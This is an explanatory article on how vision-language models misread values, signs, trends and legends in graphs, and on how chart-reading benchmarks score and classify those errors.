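# How vision-language models misread graphs: wrong values, signs, trends and legends

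## How a graph encodes numbers and how a model reads it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use such models, and researchers increasingly give them whole scientific papers to read, including the graphs. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* that authors often don't give the numbers behind a plot in the text or a table, which leaves the graph as their only source.

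The best current models read most graphs roughly right. *PlotGround* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models on 1,119 questions about figures from biology preprints. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came within 5% of the true value on 87.5% of the questions. The remaining errors tend to follow a few patterns. A model reports the nearest labelled value instead of the one the curve reaches, drops a minus sign, calls a rising curve a falling one, or takes its number from a neighbouring curve. Each of these errors comes from a particular step in reading the graph.

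### From value to position and back

Plotting software turns every data value into a position on the page. For a single axis, Sun and Xiao write the rule as u = av + b, where v is the value, u is its position, and the constants a and b depend on the limits of the axis and the size of the plotting area. On a logarithmic axis, the software applies the same rule to the logarithm of v. It also places the tick marks using the same a and b, so a reader can recover both constants from two ticks of known value and then convert any position on the axis back to a value.

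Suppose two labelled ticks lie at pixel positions p_a and p_b and carry the values v_a and v_b. A mark at pixel position p then has the value

v = v_a + (p − p_a)(v_b − v_a)/(p_b − p_a)

If two ticks at pixel positions p_a and p_b have the values v_a and v_b, the ratio (v_b − v_a)/(p_b − p_a) is the number of data units per pixel. Axis calibration is the use of ticks to work out which value each position stands for. People who recover data from published figures calibrate the axes by hand. In WebPlotDigitizer, a common program for this, the user clicks on two points of known value on each axis and types in the values, and the program converts every later click into a data value. Its manual, Automeris' *Digitize Charts*, recommends calibration points as far apart as possible.

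Calibration limits precision even when the position of each mark is known almost exactly. Sun and Xiao worked with vector figures, which store drawing instructions instead of pixels and so record positions very finely. They still recovered only three to four significant figures, because they had to reconstruct the axis from its ticks and printed labels.

There is more to a reading than the axis. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, lay out the route for a bar chart: the question names a series and a category, the legend and the x-axis labels lead to one bar, the top of the bar gives a height, and the y-axis turns the height into a number. For graphs in general, a reader has to

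1. calibrate each axis from its labelled ticks;
2. match the legend entry to the marks it names, a step known as legend binding;
3. locate the right mark, such as the top of a bar or the point on a line above a given x-value;
4. interpolate, which means estimating the value of a mark that lies between two labelled ticks;
5. attach the sign and the unit, with any multiplier printed beside the axis.

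On clean charts with at most three series, calibration looks like the weakest of these steps. Niu and colleagues drew plain bar charts and then altered one feature at a time. When they changed the bar height or swapped the legend or the x-axis labels, two small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, answered both the original and the altered chart correctly in about 95% of cases. When they changed the axis scale, the share fell to 72% for Qwen and 85% for InternVL.

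People take shortcuts through the same steps. According to *Misleading graphs in context*, they first notice visual features such as the direction of a line, then interpret the relation those features represent, and only then match it to the labelled variables. But a reader can't tell what a shape represents without scales or labels. *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* gives the example of a curve that rises and then falls on axes that have neither. The shape can also mislead. *Decision making with visualizations* describes a graph in which a population seems to drop after a predator arrives, until the reader notices that higher values are lower on the y-axis.

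### One plot, four errors

In an invented example, a plot's vertical axis has ticks labelled 20, 0 and −20 at pixel rows 100, 200 and 300. Image software counts rows from the top, so a larger row number means a lower position. Series A moves from row 240 to row 180, while Series B stays at row 150.

Calibrating from the upper two ticks gives

v = 20 + (p − 100)(0 − 20)/(200 − 100) = 20 − 0.2(p − 100)

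so each pixel downward takes off 0.2 units. Series A starts at 20 − 0.2 × 140 = −8 and ends at 20 − 0.2 × 80 = +4. It rises by 12 units and crosses zero on the way. Series B lies at 20 − 0.2 × 50 = +10.

| Reading of series A | What the reader does | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows all five steps | −8 | +4 |
| Tick snapping | Reports the nearest labelled tick | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped minus | Finds the right size and omits the sign | +8 | +4 |
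| Axis upside down | Takes values to increase downward | +8 | −4 |
| Swapped legend | Reads series B under A's name | +10 | +10 |

An error in one step can look like an error in another. A dropped minus sign and an upside-down axis both give +8 for the start of A, and only the second value distinguishes them. The dropped minus sign also makes a rising series appear to fall from +8 to +4, even though the reader has the axis the right way up. Tick snapping makes the series look completely flat. With the swapped legend, +10 is an accurate reading of the wrong line.

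Small calibration errors have smaller effects. If a reader places the lower calibration tick two pixels too low, the start of A comes out at about −7.5 when the two ticks are 20 and 0, and at about −7.7 when they are 20 and −20. This is the reason for the advice to pick calibration points that are far apart.

Misreading one tick label can make every value read from an axis wrong. *Scatteract* (Cliche, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2017), which describes an early automatic system for reading scatter plots, shows a case in which text-recognition software missed the minus sign in front of −5000 on an axis. The same error on the invented plot would leave ticks reading 20, 0 and 20. A reader who calibrated from the lower two would get +8 and −4 for series A, which is the upside-down reading. Scatteract fits a line through all the ticks and discards those that do not fit, which guards against such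 errors. It extracted the data successfully from 89% of the computer-generated test plots this way, against 71% when it calibrated from two ticks alone. Most plots came out either almost wholly right or almost wholly wrong, because a bad calibration moves every point.

Tick snapping is easy to find in current models. One of Zhang and colleagues' bar charts has axis labels from 0 to 4 and a bar with a true value of 4.99, which runs visibly past the last gridline. Eight of the sixteen models answered exactly 4. Some written guidance even recommends tick snapping. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (2026) reproduces automatically extracted instructions for chart questions, one of which tells a model to go to the nearest labelled gridline or tick and not to estimate between lines. A model that followed this instruction here would report 0 for −8.

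### From patches to words

The survey *Efficient Inference for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that modern vision-language models have converged on three components: a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. Nothing in this basic design carries out the calibration formula.

The vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called vectors. Most encoders first cut the image into small squares, or patches, and produce one vector for each. The encoder then uses the vectors to refine one another, so that each reflects the wider image as well as its own patch, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *Vision*, the documentation for Claude's image input, gives a patch size of 28 by 28 pixels; OpenAI gives 32 by 32 for many of its models. Some models then combine patches into fewer vectors. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, merges each two-by-two block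 of visual features into one, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 vectors, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each of those vectors covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels.

On the invented plot, 28 pixels span 5.6 units and 56 pixels span 11.2, nearly the whole rise of series A. The error can be smaller than 5.6 units, because a vector can also encode where within its patch a line runs. But the vectors don't give the exact row as a number, and the language model receives only the vectors, so it can't count pixels.

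Fine detail may disappear before the image reaches the encoder. Anthropic's system shrinks a picture of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 2,576 by 1,449 for its newer models and to 1,456 by 819 for the others. In the smallest version, a minus sign that was six pixels wide is reduced to a little over two.

The adapter passes the encoder's output to the language model. The adapter in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) is a small network that converts each patch vector separately into the format the language model uses for tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, a digit or a minus sign. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen 2.5 VL. Other models feed the image into intermediate layers of the language model instead. A misreading could begin in the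 encoder, the adapter or the language model, and Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues built a set of scatter-plot tasks to find out which (*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, 2025).

### Why the answer is text and not a measurement

The language model writes its answer one token at a time. If x is the image, q the question and a₁, a₂ and so on the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

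P(a₁ | x, q) × P(a₂ | x, q, a₁) × P(a₃ | x, q, a₁, a₂) × …

Each factor depends on the image, but also on the question, the tokens already written and what the model learned in training about which numbers tend to appear in such places. A person who measures the invented plot with a ruler and is off by one pixel gets a value that is off by 0.2 units. In text, a small change can produce a much larger error. The answers "−8" and "8" differ by one character, but the positions they describe are 80 pixels apart.

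The numbers that models produce show signs of this origin. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested models on pictures of clocks, ammeters and other instruments. Many tended to answer "10:10" for a clock whatever time it showed, and the numerical answers of the models it analysed clustered at multiples of ten, even when the models reasoned at length. The paper suggests, without proving it, that round numbers are more common in the training data. In one example, an ammeter reads 20 amperes. GPT-5 worked out correctly that the ten small divisions between 20 and 40 meant 2 amperes each, but it judged the pointer to be slightly left of 30 and answered 26. Its written reasoning has the form of a measurement but starts from a poor estimate of the pointer's position.

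Anthropic describes Claude's coordinate outputs as approximate. OpenAI says its models struggle to locate things precisely in an image and to read graphs in which colours or line styles vary.

A number generated this way also comes without the pixel position that would let someone check it. *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026) describes a program that draws a model's values back onto the chart for correction. The user has to calibrate the axes first, as in WebPlotDigitizer, because the model's table of values does not give each value's position on the image.

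A model can also use software tools to measure a graph. *ChartAgent* (Srishankar, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o breaks a question into steps and calls ordinary software to find the axis ticks, detect the legend, isolate a bar and interpolate between pixel positions. When these tools work, the model reports a number calculated from the image. The model still chooses the tools and judges their output, so a wrong legend match can lead to a precise measurement of the wrong series.

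GPT-Vision, which OpenAI released in 2023 as its first widely available model of this type, already made several of these errors. *Grounded Intuition of GPT-Vision's Abilities with Scientific Images* (Hwang, Head and Callison-Burch, 2023) closely examines its descriptions of 21 images, four of them graphs. On three graphs whose top tick had no label, GPT-Vision misjudged where the axis ended. In one case it put the upper limit at 60, the last printed number, although the plot went on to 70. It was also imprecise about trends. It described one curve in a line graph as starting slightly higher than another when it started much lower, at about 20% accuracy against 40%, and it placed a crossing of two curves at 2.6 billion model parameters when they crossed between 0.4 and 0.8 billion. Four graphs are far too few to show how often such errors occur.

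## How misreadings are scored and classified

Benchmarks for graph reading differ in how close an answer has to be to the true value, where that value comes from and how they compare the two, so a percentage means little without these details. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on PlotGround, which accepts answers within 5% of the true value. Its score would have been different with a tolerance of 1% or 10%.

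### How close an answer has to be

The strictest rule is exact match, which accepts only answers equal to the reference. It suits category names and numbers printed on the chart, but not values that the reader has to estimate. On the invented plot, each pixel covers 0.2 units, so no reader could tell −8 from −8.05.

PlotQA (2020) and ChartQA (2022), two widely used sets of chart questions, allow some error in numerical answers. A number counts as correct if its relative error is at most 5%, while any other answer must match exactly. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this measure, called relaxed accuracy, as the standard for numerical answers.

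If r is the reading and v the true value, the relative error is |r − v| / |v|. A 5% tolerance therefore allows a smaller absolute error as the true value approaches zero. At −8 on the invented plot, the tolerance is 0.4 units, or two pixels. At 0.5 it is 0.025 units, an eighth of a pixel. At zero the relative error is undefined, and only an exact answer could count as correct. Yet a point at 0.5 is no harder to read than one at −8, since both lie between labelled ticks on the same axis.

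For large values the rule can be far too generous. Five per cent of 2020 is 101, so a model that answered 1950 to a question about the year 2020 would get credit. Moured and colleagues list years among the cases where the tolerance causes problems. The tolerance also depends on where a scale puts its zero. It is one degree for a temperature of 20 °C, but almost 15 degrees for the same temperature in kelvin, 293. The rule works best on a logarithmic axis, where equal ratios cover equal distances. If each factor of ten spans 100 pixels, 5% is about two pixels anywhere on the axis.

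One remedy is to accept an answer that meets either an absolute or a relative tolerance. Ravishankara (2026), in *PlotChain*, scores engineering plots this way and sets both tolerances separately for each type of plot and each quantity. On the invented plot, an absolute tolerance of 0.4 would allow a two-pixel error whether the true value is 0.5, 0 or −8. However, Ravishankara warns that changing the tolerances can change the ranking of models.

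Another approach is to have an expert set the range of accepted answers for each chart. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, gives two examples. On a contour map of wind speeds, any answer from 140 to 150 miles per hour may be acceptable, while a children's growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to within half a centimetre. For a height of 101 cm, a 5% tolerance would allow an error of about 5 cm, ten times what the expert allows.

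### What a single number hides

A pass-or-fail score doesn't measure the size of an error. The table below shows how several readings of the start of series A, where the true value is −8, score under the 5% rule. The first two readings come from placing the lower calibration tick two pixels too low.

| Reading | Cause | Error in pixels | Relative error | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7.72 | Calibrated from 20 and −20 | 1.4 | 3.5% | Yes |
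| −7.45 | Calibrated from 20 and 0 | 2.7 | 6.9% | No |
| 0 | Tick snapping | 40 | 100% | No |
| +8 | Dropped minus | 80 | 200% | No |
| +10 | Swapped legend | 90 | 225% | No |

An error of less than three pixels is marked wrong, just like a dropped minus sign, even though such a small error would rarely change anyone's conclusion and a missing sign easily could.

A sign error always has a relative error of 200%, whatever the value, because |−v − v| / |v| = 2. That should make it easy to find, but an average can bury it. The mean absolute percentage error of n readings is

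MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |rᵢ − vᵢ| / |vᵢ|

If a model makes 100 readings and each is off by 3%, its mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is 3%. If 99 readings are off by 1% and the last has the right size but the wrong sign, which is a 200% error, the MAPE is (99 × 1% + 200%) / 100 = 2.99%. The two scores are almost the same, although only the second set contains a serious mistake. The median error would hide the mistake even more, because it is 1% for the second set.

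A relative error of 200% does not prove that the sign is wrong, either. Reading 1.5 for a true value of 0.5 also gives 200%, and on the invented plot that is an error of five pixels. The only reliable way to find sign errors is to compare the signs directly and report the count separately.

Averages over repeated attempts also hide how consistent a model's answers are. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on images from the life sciences, with three attempts at each question. The best average was 26.5%. No model got more than 17% of the questions right on all three attempts, though the best got about 40% right at least once. Someone who asks a model only once can't tell whether it would give the same answer again.

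### Where the true values come from

A benchmark's reference answers can be wrong too. The safest way to avoid this is to draw the graphs from known numbers. Ravishankara's program picks the parameters of a plot, draws it and calculates the answers from the same parameters, so nobody has to read them off the plot. It rounds the true values to a precision a reader could plausibly reach. PlotChain contains 450 such plots, 30 for each of 15 types, including stress–strain curves, pump curves and frequency spectra.

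Ravishankara tested four models in January 2026. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 80.4% of the requested values within tolerance. Results varied by type of plot. All four models correctly read every resistor plot, which is a straight line of current against voltage. On frequency-response plots of bandpass filters, which let through only a band of frequencies, they got between 7% and 23% of the final values right. Those values have to be calculated from several points on the curve.

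Plots drawn for benchmarks such as PlotChain are cleaner than many published ones. Ravishankara says they may lack features such as compression, inconsistent styling, handwritten notes and overprinted legends. A high PlotChain score could therefore overstate how well a model reads a scanned figure.

Human annotation works on real images, but the annotators have to read them first. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* presents MeasureBench, a benchmark of clocks and gauges that gives each instrument an interval of acceptable readings, such as 64 ± 2 psi for a pressure gauge. One person labelled each photograph, another checked the label, and a third settled disagreements. The best model of 2025, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 30.2% of the photographed instruments right when scored against these intervals, though it named the correct unit 96.2% of the time.

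Experts can disagree about a chart even after careful review. One Chartography question asks for the median height of a four-year-old girl, rounded to the nearest half centimetre. Garre and colleagues give the answer as 101.0 cm, while Surge AI's launch post gives 100.5 cm. Both accept any answer from 100 to 101 cm, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the score, but under exact-match scoring it would determine which models passed.

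When researchers deposit data with a paper, a model's reading of a real figure can be scored against numbers that nobody had to read from it. Such data are available for only some figures, and the file has to match the figure. If the file holds raw measurements while the figure shows averages, or if the researchers corrected only one of them, a correct reading will count as an error.

### Automated judges and lucky answers

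Models often answer in sentences, so scoring them means deciding whether "roughly minus eight" agrees with −8. Fixed rules can get this wrong. If an answer contains several numbers, MeasureBench's script takes the rightmost one, so it would grade "−8, on an axis that ends at 20" as 20. Moured and colleagues found that string comparison can disadvantage models that write longer answers.

Many newer benchmarks use a language model as the judge instead. Chartography's judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, receives the question, the expert's answer with any range, and the response, but not the chart. This prevents it from substituting its own reading for the expert's, but if the expert is wrong, the judge can't detect the error and marks a correct reading as wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash also graded its own answers, which came third among the configurations tested.

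How often such judges go wrong depends on the answers they grade. Lau and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-mini, with human graders on 4,685 responses and found 99.9% agreement. Their reference answers are short, so responses are easy to check against them. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had three models grade the same 25,560 responses. Each pair of models agreed on about 98% of them and disagreed on between 450 and 500. The choice of judge hardly changed the overall scores. But agreement between judges can't reveal a mistake they all make, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a human check would still be desirable.

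Even a perfect judge of final answers will give credit for errors that cancel out. On the invented plot, someone who thinks the axis is upside down reads the start of series A as +8. If they then wrongly add a minus sign, they get −8 and full marks. In a real case from MeasureBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the scale divisions on a measuring cylinder, made another mistake that offset the first, and gave the correct volume of 66 ml. MeasureBench found that such cancellations are frequent and warns that they inflate accuracy.

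PlotChain tries to detect this by also asking for intermediate values, such as the height of a peak used to calculate the final answer. GPT-4o got 68.3% of the intermediate values right but only 57.0% of the final ones, which suggests that it read some values correctly but then miscalculated. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on the final values, at 83.1% against 76.5%. This doesn't show that its errors cancelled out, because the intermediate and final values are different quantities and some are easier to read than others. Finding lucky answers would require checking how often a model gets a final value right after getting an intermediate value wrong on the same plot.

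### Chartography

Chartography combines several of these choices in a test on charts that professionals use at work. Its 100 questions come from fields such as medicine, finance, manufacturing and engineering. The charts include survival curves, wind roses, candlestick charts of share prices and three-dimensional surfaces. Eighty-one of the charts came from online sources, including Wikimedia and US government agencies, and the question writers made the other 19.

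A practitioner wrote each question and listed every value to read and every calculation to perform. Three more experts then checked the question. Fifty-one answers have at least one acceptable range, 25 are exact numbers and 24 are categories, such as a set of wind directions. If a question asks for several things, the model must get all of them right, which makes the test a good deal harder. In PlotChain, which has the same rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 77.7% of the final values right, but got every value right on only 61.3% of the plots.

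In July 2026, Garre and colleagues tested 18 models, some at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 30 configurations. Each configuration answered every question 20 times without software tools. GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting did best, with 45.0% of its 2,000 answers correct. The others scored between 9.0% and 39.5%.

The paper gives a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points for the top score. That is narrower than the 2.2 points expected from 2,000 independent attempts at the same success rate, so it can only reflect how much the score varies when a model repeats the same 100 questions. The score could change much more with a different set of 100 charts.

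Garre and colleagues compare the result with the best scores of current models on three earlier benchmarks. ChartQAPro includes dashboards and infographics as well as ordinary charts, ChartMuseum uses a variety of real-world charts, and CharXiv uses figures from scientific preprints.

| Benchmark | Number of charts | How it grades numbers | Best score in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | 100 | Expert range, or exact match | 45% |
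| ChartQAPro | 1,341 | 5% tolerance | 72% |
| ChartMuseum | 928 | Model as judge, mostly labelled values and comparisons | 86% |
| CharXiv | 2,323 | Model as judge, labelled values | 93% |

Part of the gap comes from how Surge AI chose the questions. It tested each candidate question on frontier models and kept it only if at least one model failed in a meaningful way. The 45% is therefore not an estimate of how often a model reads everyday charts correctly, even everyday professional ones. The selection probably also disadvantages the models used for screening, since their failures helped decide which questions stayed.

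The older scores may overstate how well models read charts. The data company Mercor has extended CharXiv with held-out material, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.9%, compared with 92.1% on the original. The new material may be harder, or some of the original charts may have been in models' training data. People also make mistakes on these tests. The *ChartMuseum Leaderboard* lists human accuracy as 93% overall and 98.2% on questions that depend mainly on the visual part of the chart.

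Newer models have since overtaken the July result. On the leaderboard for Surge AI's *Chartography* on 23 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. An increase of more than 26 points in four months is too large for variation between attempts to explain. Some of it could come from exposure to the test, because Surge AI published the questions and answers in July. The improvement is uneven, and Grok 4.7 scored 14.7%, down from 20.5% for Grok 4.6.

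### Changing the chart

A model that correctly answers a published chart question may have guessed from the wording or remembered the chart from training. One way to check whether it read the chart is to change one thing in a copy, called a counterfactual variant, and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Niu and colleagues altered bar charts in this way, but they started from charts drawn for the purpose.

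Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to existing benchmarks. They had a model write code to reproduce each chart and revise the code up to five times until the copy matched, and people checked the difficult cases. They then generated ten variants of each chart, with different data but the same chart type and task, and recalculated the answer for each variant. This gave them variants for 440 questions about 321 charts.

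The evaluation covered 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives average accuracy for the nine proprietary models. Its last column covers only the questions a model answered correctly on the original chart.

| Source of the charts | Original chart | Redrawn with the same data | Variants with new data | Variants after a correct original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
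| ChartQA | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 92.9% |
| CharXiv | 59.2% | 65.0% | 61.6% | 72.6% |
| ChartMuseum | 56.7% | 57.1% | 44.7% | 57.9% |

Redrawing the charts made them no harder and, if anything, slightly easier, perhaps because the copies are sharper than the originals. When Jiang and colleagues reduced the resolution of the ChartMuseum copies, this small advantage disappeared for the five GPT models they tested. So the fall from 56.7% to 44.7% on ChartMuseum must come mainly from the new data.

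On CharXiv, the models failed more than a quarter of the variants of charts that they had previously read correctly. These failures do not show in the overall average, which rose slightly because the models also succeeded on charts that they had previously misread.

Not all of these failures show that the original answer was a guess. A model that sometimes gets a difficult chart right by luck will do worse on the variants even if it reads every chart the same way. New data can also make a chart harder. In one variant, a line peaks at a month that the axis doesn't label. GPT-5.4 worked out the month, while the other models shown chose nearby text. But luck doesn't explain everything. Across five GPT models, Jiang and colleagues counted 321 cases on ChartMuseum in which a model solved the original and then failed on variants. In 216 of them, the model failed again in both further runs.

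When a model answers a variant incorrectly, Jiang and colleagues call the prediction stale if it repeats the model's original answer and a noisy update if it is a new wrong answer. On ChartMuseum, when the proprietary models had answered the original question correctly, they gave stale answers to 9.4% of the variants and noisy ones to 32.7%, so most of their failures were new misreadings. The open models gave stale answers more often, at 15.8%.

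One stale answer came from a chart of the ages at which people take up and drop various activities. The question was which "time waster" lasts longest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered "Watching TV" for the original chart and gave the same answer for a variant, where it was wrong. Its explanation of the variant repeated details that fitted the original better. This is consistent with the model remembering the original, but the variant also had a similar overall shape, and Jiang and colleagues caution that their tests can't separate memory from ordinary misreading.

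Adding noise tests something different, because the correct answer stays the same. Moured and colleagues damaged ChartQA images in ten ways, including blur, fading and speckles, and added typos to the questions. They set three levels of difficulty using a study with 42 people. At the easy level, at least 90% could still read the chart. The hard level was the most severe at which anyone could still read it.

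The models in this test date from 2023 to early 2025, so its figures are mostly of historical interest. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate, fell from 87.8% on clean images to 85.5% at the easy level and 49.9% at the hard level. Most people also had trouble with the hard images, so the 49.9% doesn't mean that the model was worse than a human reader. Some models trained specifically on charts were much more fragile. ChartInstruct lost 28 points at the easy level, where nearly all the human participants could read the images.

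Moured and colleagues also combine the results into a robustness score, which is harder to interpret than the raw losses. If A is a model's accuracy on clean charts and Aₓ its accuracy on damaged ones, the score for each level is

1 − (1 − Aₓ) / ((Aₓ/A)² + 1/A)

The paper describes this score as running from zero for complete failure to one for no loss, but when accuracy on damaged charts (Aₓ) is zero, the formula gives 1 − A, where A is accuracy on clean charts. If two models get every damaged chart wrong, one with 60% accuracy on clean charts would score 0.4, and one with 90% would score 0.1.

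The most drastic change is to replace the chart with a plain black image. Four of the models still got between 8% and 18% of the ChartQA questions right. They could answer some questions from general knowledge, such as the leading cause of death in the United States, and guess the answers to others. For example, most models guessed between 28 and 30 for the missing number in the sequence 24, _, 32, 33, 42. The reference answer is 29, so the 5% tolerance accepts all of these guesses.

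### Sorting errors by kind

Finding out which steps fail requires examining the wrong answers. Garre and colleagues did this for Chartography and describe several recurring kinds of error, without counting them. Models overlooked thin or faint features. In one flow diagram, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Models also chose the right curve and then misjudged its position, in one case reading a peak two gridlines too low. Three-dimensional surfaces gave some of the lowest scores. Models also broke conventions that practitioners take for granted, such as not extending a design curve beyond its plotted range. Often the method and formula were right, but a single misread value made the result wrong. These errors are hard to catch because nearly everything else in the explanation is correct.

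Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, sorted errors more systematically. They used a test of visualization literacy, the ability to read and interpret charts, which had 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. To make remembered answers useless, they used a version of the charts drawn from new synthetic data. Each of four models answered every question five times with the options in different orders and explained its choice in up to five sentences. Qwen3-VL got 86% right, Claude Sonnet 4 75%, Gemini 2.5 73% and GPT-5 49%. The researchers then read all 309 wrong answers and sorted the problems into four groups:

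- *Translation barriers* concern the question. The model calculates a difference when asked for a range, for example.
- *Visual perception barriers* include misread colours, misread values and attention to the wrong bar or segment.
- *Visual reasoning barriers* arise after the reading, when a model compares values wrongly or leaves some of them out.
- *Coherence barriers* are contradictions between the explanation and the answer, or answers that change with the order of the options.

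A single answer can fall into more than one group. One question asked how many Asian countries had slower internet than South Korea. Claude read South Korea's speed as about 14.5 megabits per second and listed ten countries as slower, including China and Vietnam, which it had read as 16.8. It then answered 11. The correct answer was eight, the number left on its list without China and Vietnam. Its readings were accurate enough to answer the question, but it made mistakes in both comparing and counting them.

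The paper breaks down errors by chart type only for Claude. Misread values made up a large share of its failures on pie charts and stacked bars, while its errors on line and area charts were spread more evenly over reasoning and coherence. The classification relies on the models' explanations, so an error may be misclassified if the explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer.

In VIALS, which covers more recent models, Lau and colleagues took each question that a model answered wrongly at least once and had a language model choose the main cause from seven categories. Four of these categories concern reading or interpreting the image, and they accounted for 83% to 93% of the errors, depending on the model.

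| Main cause | Share of errors across the ten models |
|---|---|
| Miscounting or misjudging a visible quantity | 28–42% |
| Choosing the wrong value, label or feature | 13–26% |
| Overlooking visible evidence | 12–21% |
| Misunderstanding the structure or conventions of the image | 14–22% |
| Faulty calculation | 4–11% |
| Misapplied scientific principle | 2–6% |
| Invented finding | 0–4% |

This agrees with Chartography, in which Garre and colleagues found that models misread graphs more often than they miscalculate. The exact share of each cause is less certain because a language model classified the failures and had to pick a single cause even when several errors followed one another.

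They also can't be applied to graphs. Only about 14% of the questions in VIALS use flow cytometry plots, which show the measured properties of individual cells. Most of the others concern protein blots, microscope images of cells, evolutionary trees, maps of DNA and molecular structures. The largest category includes failures to count cells, colonies or bands, which people rarely need to do when reading a value from a curve.

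## Imprecise values on linear and logarithmic axes

Value extraction means recovering the number that a plotted mark represents. On a chart without printed values, the reader locates the edge or centre of the mark, finds the ticks on either side, estimates what fraction of the way the mark lies from the lower tick to the upper, and converts that fraction into a value. For example, a bar that ends 60% of the way from 20 to 40 on a linear axis represents 32.

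### What goes wrong at each step

Depending on the chart, a value is read from the top edge of a bar, the centre of a scatter point or the middle line of a box plot. A segment of a stacked bar requires reading two edges, because its value is the difference between them. On any chart, an error in position causes an error in the value. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* attributes most wrong readings of gauges and other instruments to small perceptual errors. One model read an ammeter as 4.4 amperes when the pointer was one small division higher, at 4.5. This relative error of 2.2% would be accepted at a tolerance of 5% but not at 2%.

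Picking the ticks is harder when only a few have labels and the reader has to count the small ones in between. Suppose ten small divisions separate 20 from 40, and a bar ends at the third. Each division represents 2, so the bar's value is 26. A reader who thinks there are only five divisions gets 32. The models in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* also often miscounted the digits in tick values above about 100,000, which put the answer off by a factor of ten or more.

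The same error in the estimated fraction puts the value further off when the labels are farther apart. If a reader reads 60% as 50%, the value is off by 2 units on an axis labelled every 20 units, but by only half a unit on one labelled every 5. Garre and colleagues list sparsely labelled axes among the places where models misread the professional charts in Chartography. Duan and colleagues also found cases in which a model stated no value but made a comparison that implied it had misread one.

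The final step, converting a point's position to a value, is simple arithmetic on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis it involves a power of ten, so a small error in position can become a large error in value.

Models usually know the steps for reading a value. In the MeasureBench tests of 2025, they identified the instrument, worked out the tick spacing and tried to interpolate. Detailed instructions for each type of instrument raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on photographs only from 30.2% to 31.8%, and GPT-5's from 19.8% to 19.9%. Extra reasoning also made little difference on MeasureBench, but it helped more on Chartography. Garre and colleagues ran twelve models on Chartography at two reasoning settings. Eleven did better at the higher setting, and the median gain across all twelve was 4.5 percentage points. However, Chartography questions often involve calculations, which more reasoning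 can improve even if the model reads the chart no better.

### Small errors on a logarithmic axis

On a logarithmic axis, each factor of ten, called a decade, covers the same distance. If a decade covers L pixels, a mark that lies p pixels above a tick of value v_a has the value

v = v_a × 10^(p/L)

A reader who places the mark d pixels too high gets the reading

r = v_a × 10^((p + d)/L) = v × 10^(d/L)

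On a logarithmic axis where each factor of ten spans L pixels, misreading a mark's position by d pixels multiplies the value by 10^(d/L). The relative error is therefore 10^(d/L) − 1, wherever the mark is on the axis.

| Mark placed too high by | 50 pixels per decade | 100 pixels per decade | 200 pixels per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 4.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 2 pixels | 9.6% | 4.7% | 2.3% |
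| 5 pixels | 25.9% | 12.2% | 5.9% |
| 7.5 pixels | 41.3% | 18.9% | 9.0% |
| 10 pixels | 58.5% | 25.9% | 12.2% |

Zhang and colleagues give an example from PlotGround in which a model answered 300 for a point with a true value of 252.59. The relative error is 47.41 / 252.59, or about 19%. Solving the formula for the displacement gives

d = L × log₁₀(300 / 252.59) = 0.0747 × L

On a logarithmic axis with 100 pixels per decade, the wrong answer is only about 7.5 pixels from the right one, roughly a quarter of the width of a 28-pixel image patch.

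On a 300-pixel linear axis from 0 to 1,000, an error of 7.5 pixels is always 25 units, which is 10% of 250 but 50% of 50. On a logarithmic axis of the same length from 1 to 1,000, the same error is 19% of either value. A logarithmic axis therefore makes large values harder to read precisely, and small values easier, than a linear one does.

Logarithmic axes in scientific figures often have few pixels per decade. PlotGround shows models the whole figure with its longer side reduced to at most 1,600 pixels, and a single panel may take up only a small part of it. If the panel's axis is 300 pixels long and covers six decades, a 5% error in a value is about one pixel and a 2% error is less than half a pixel.

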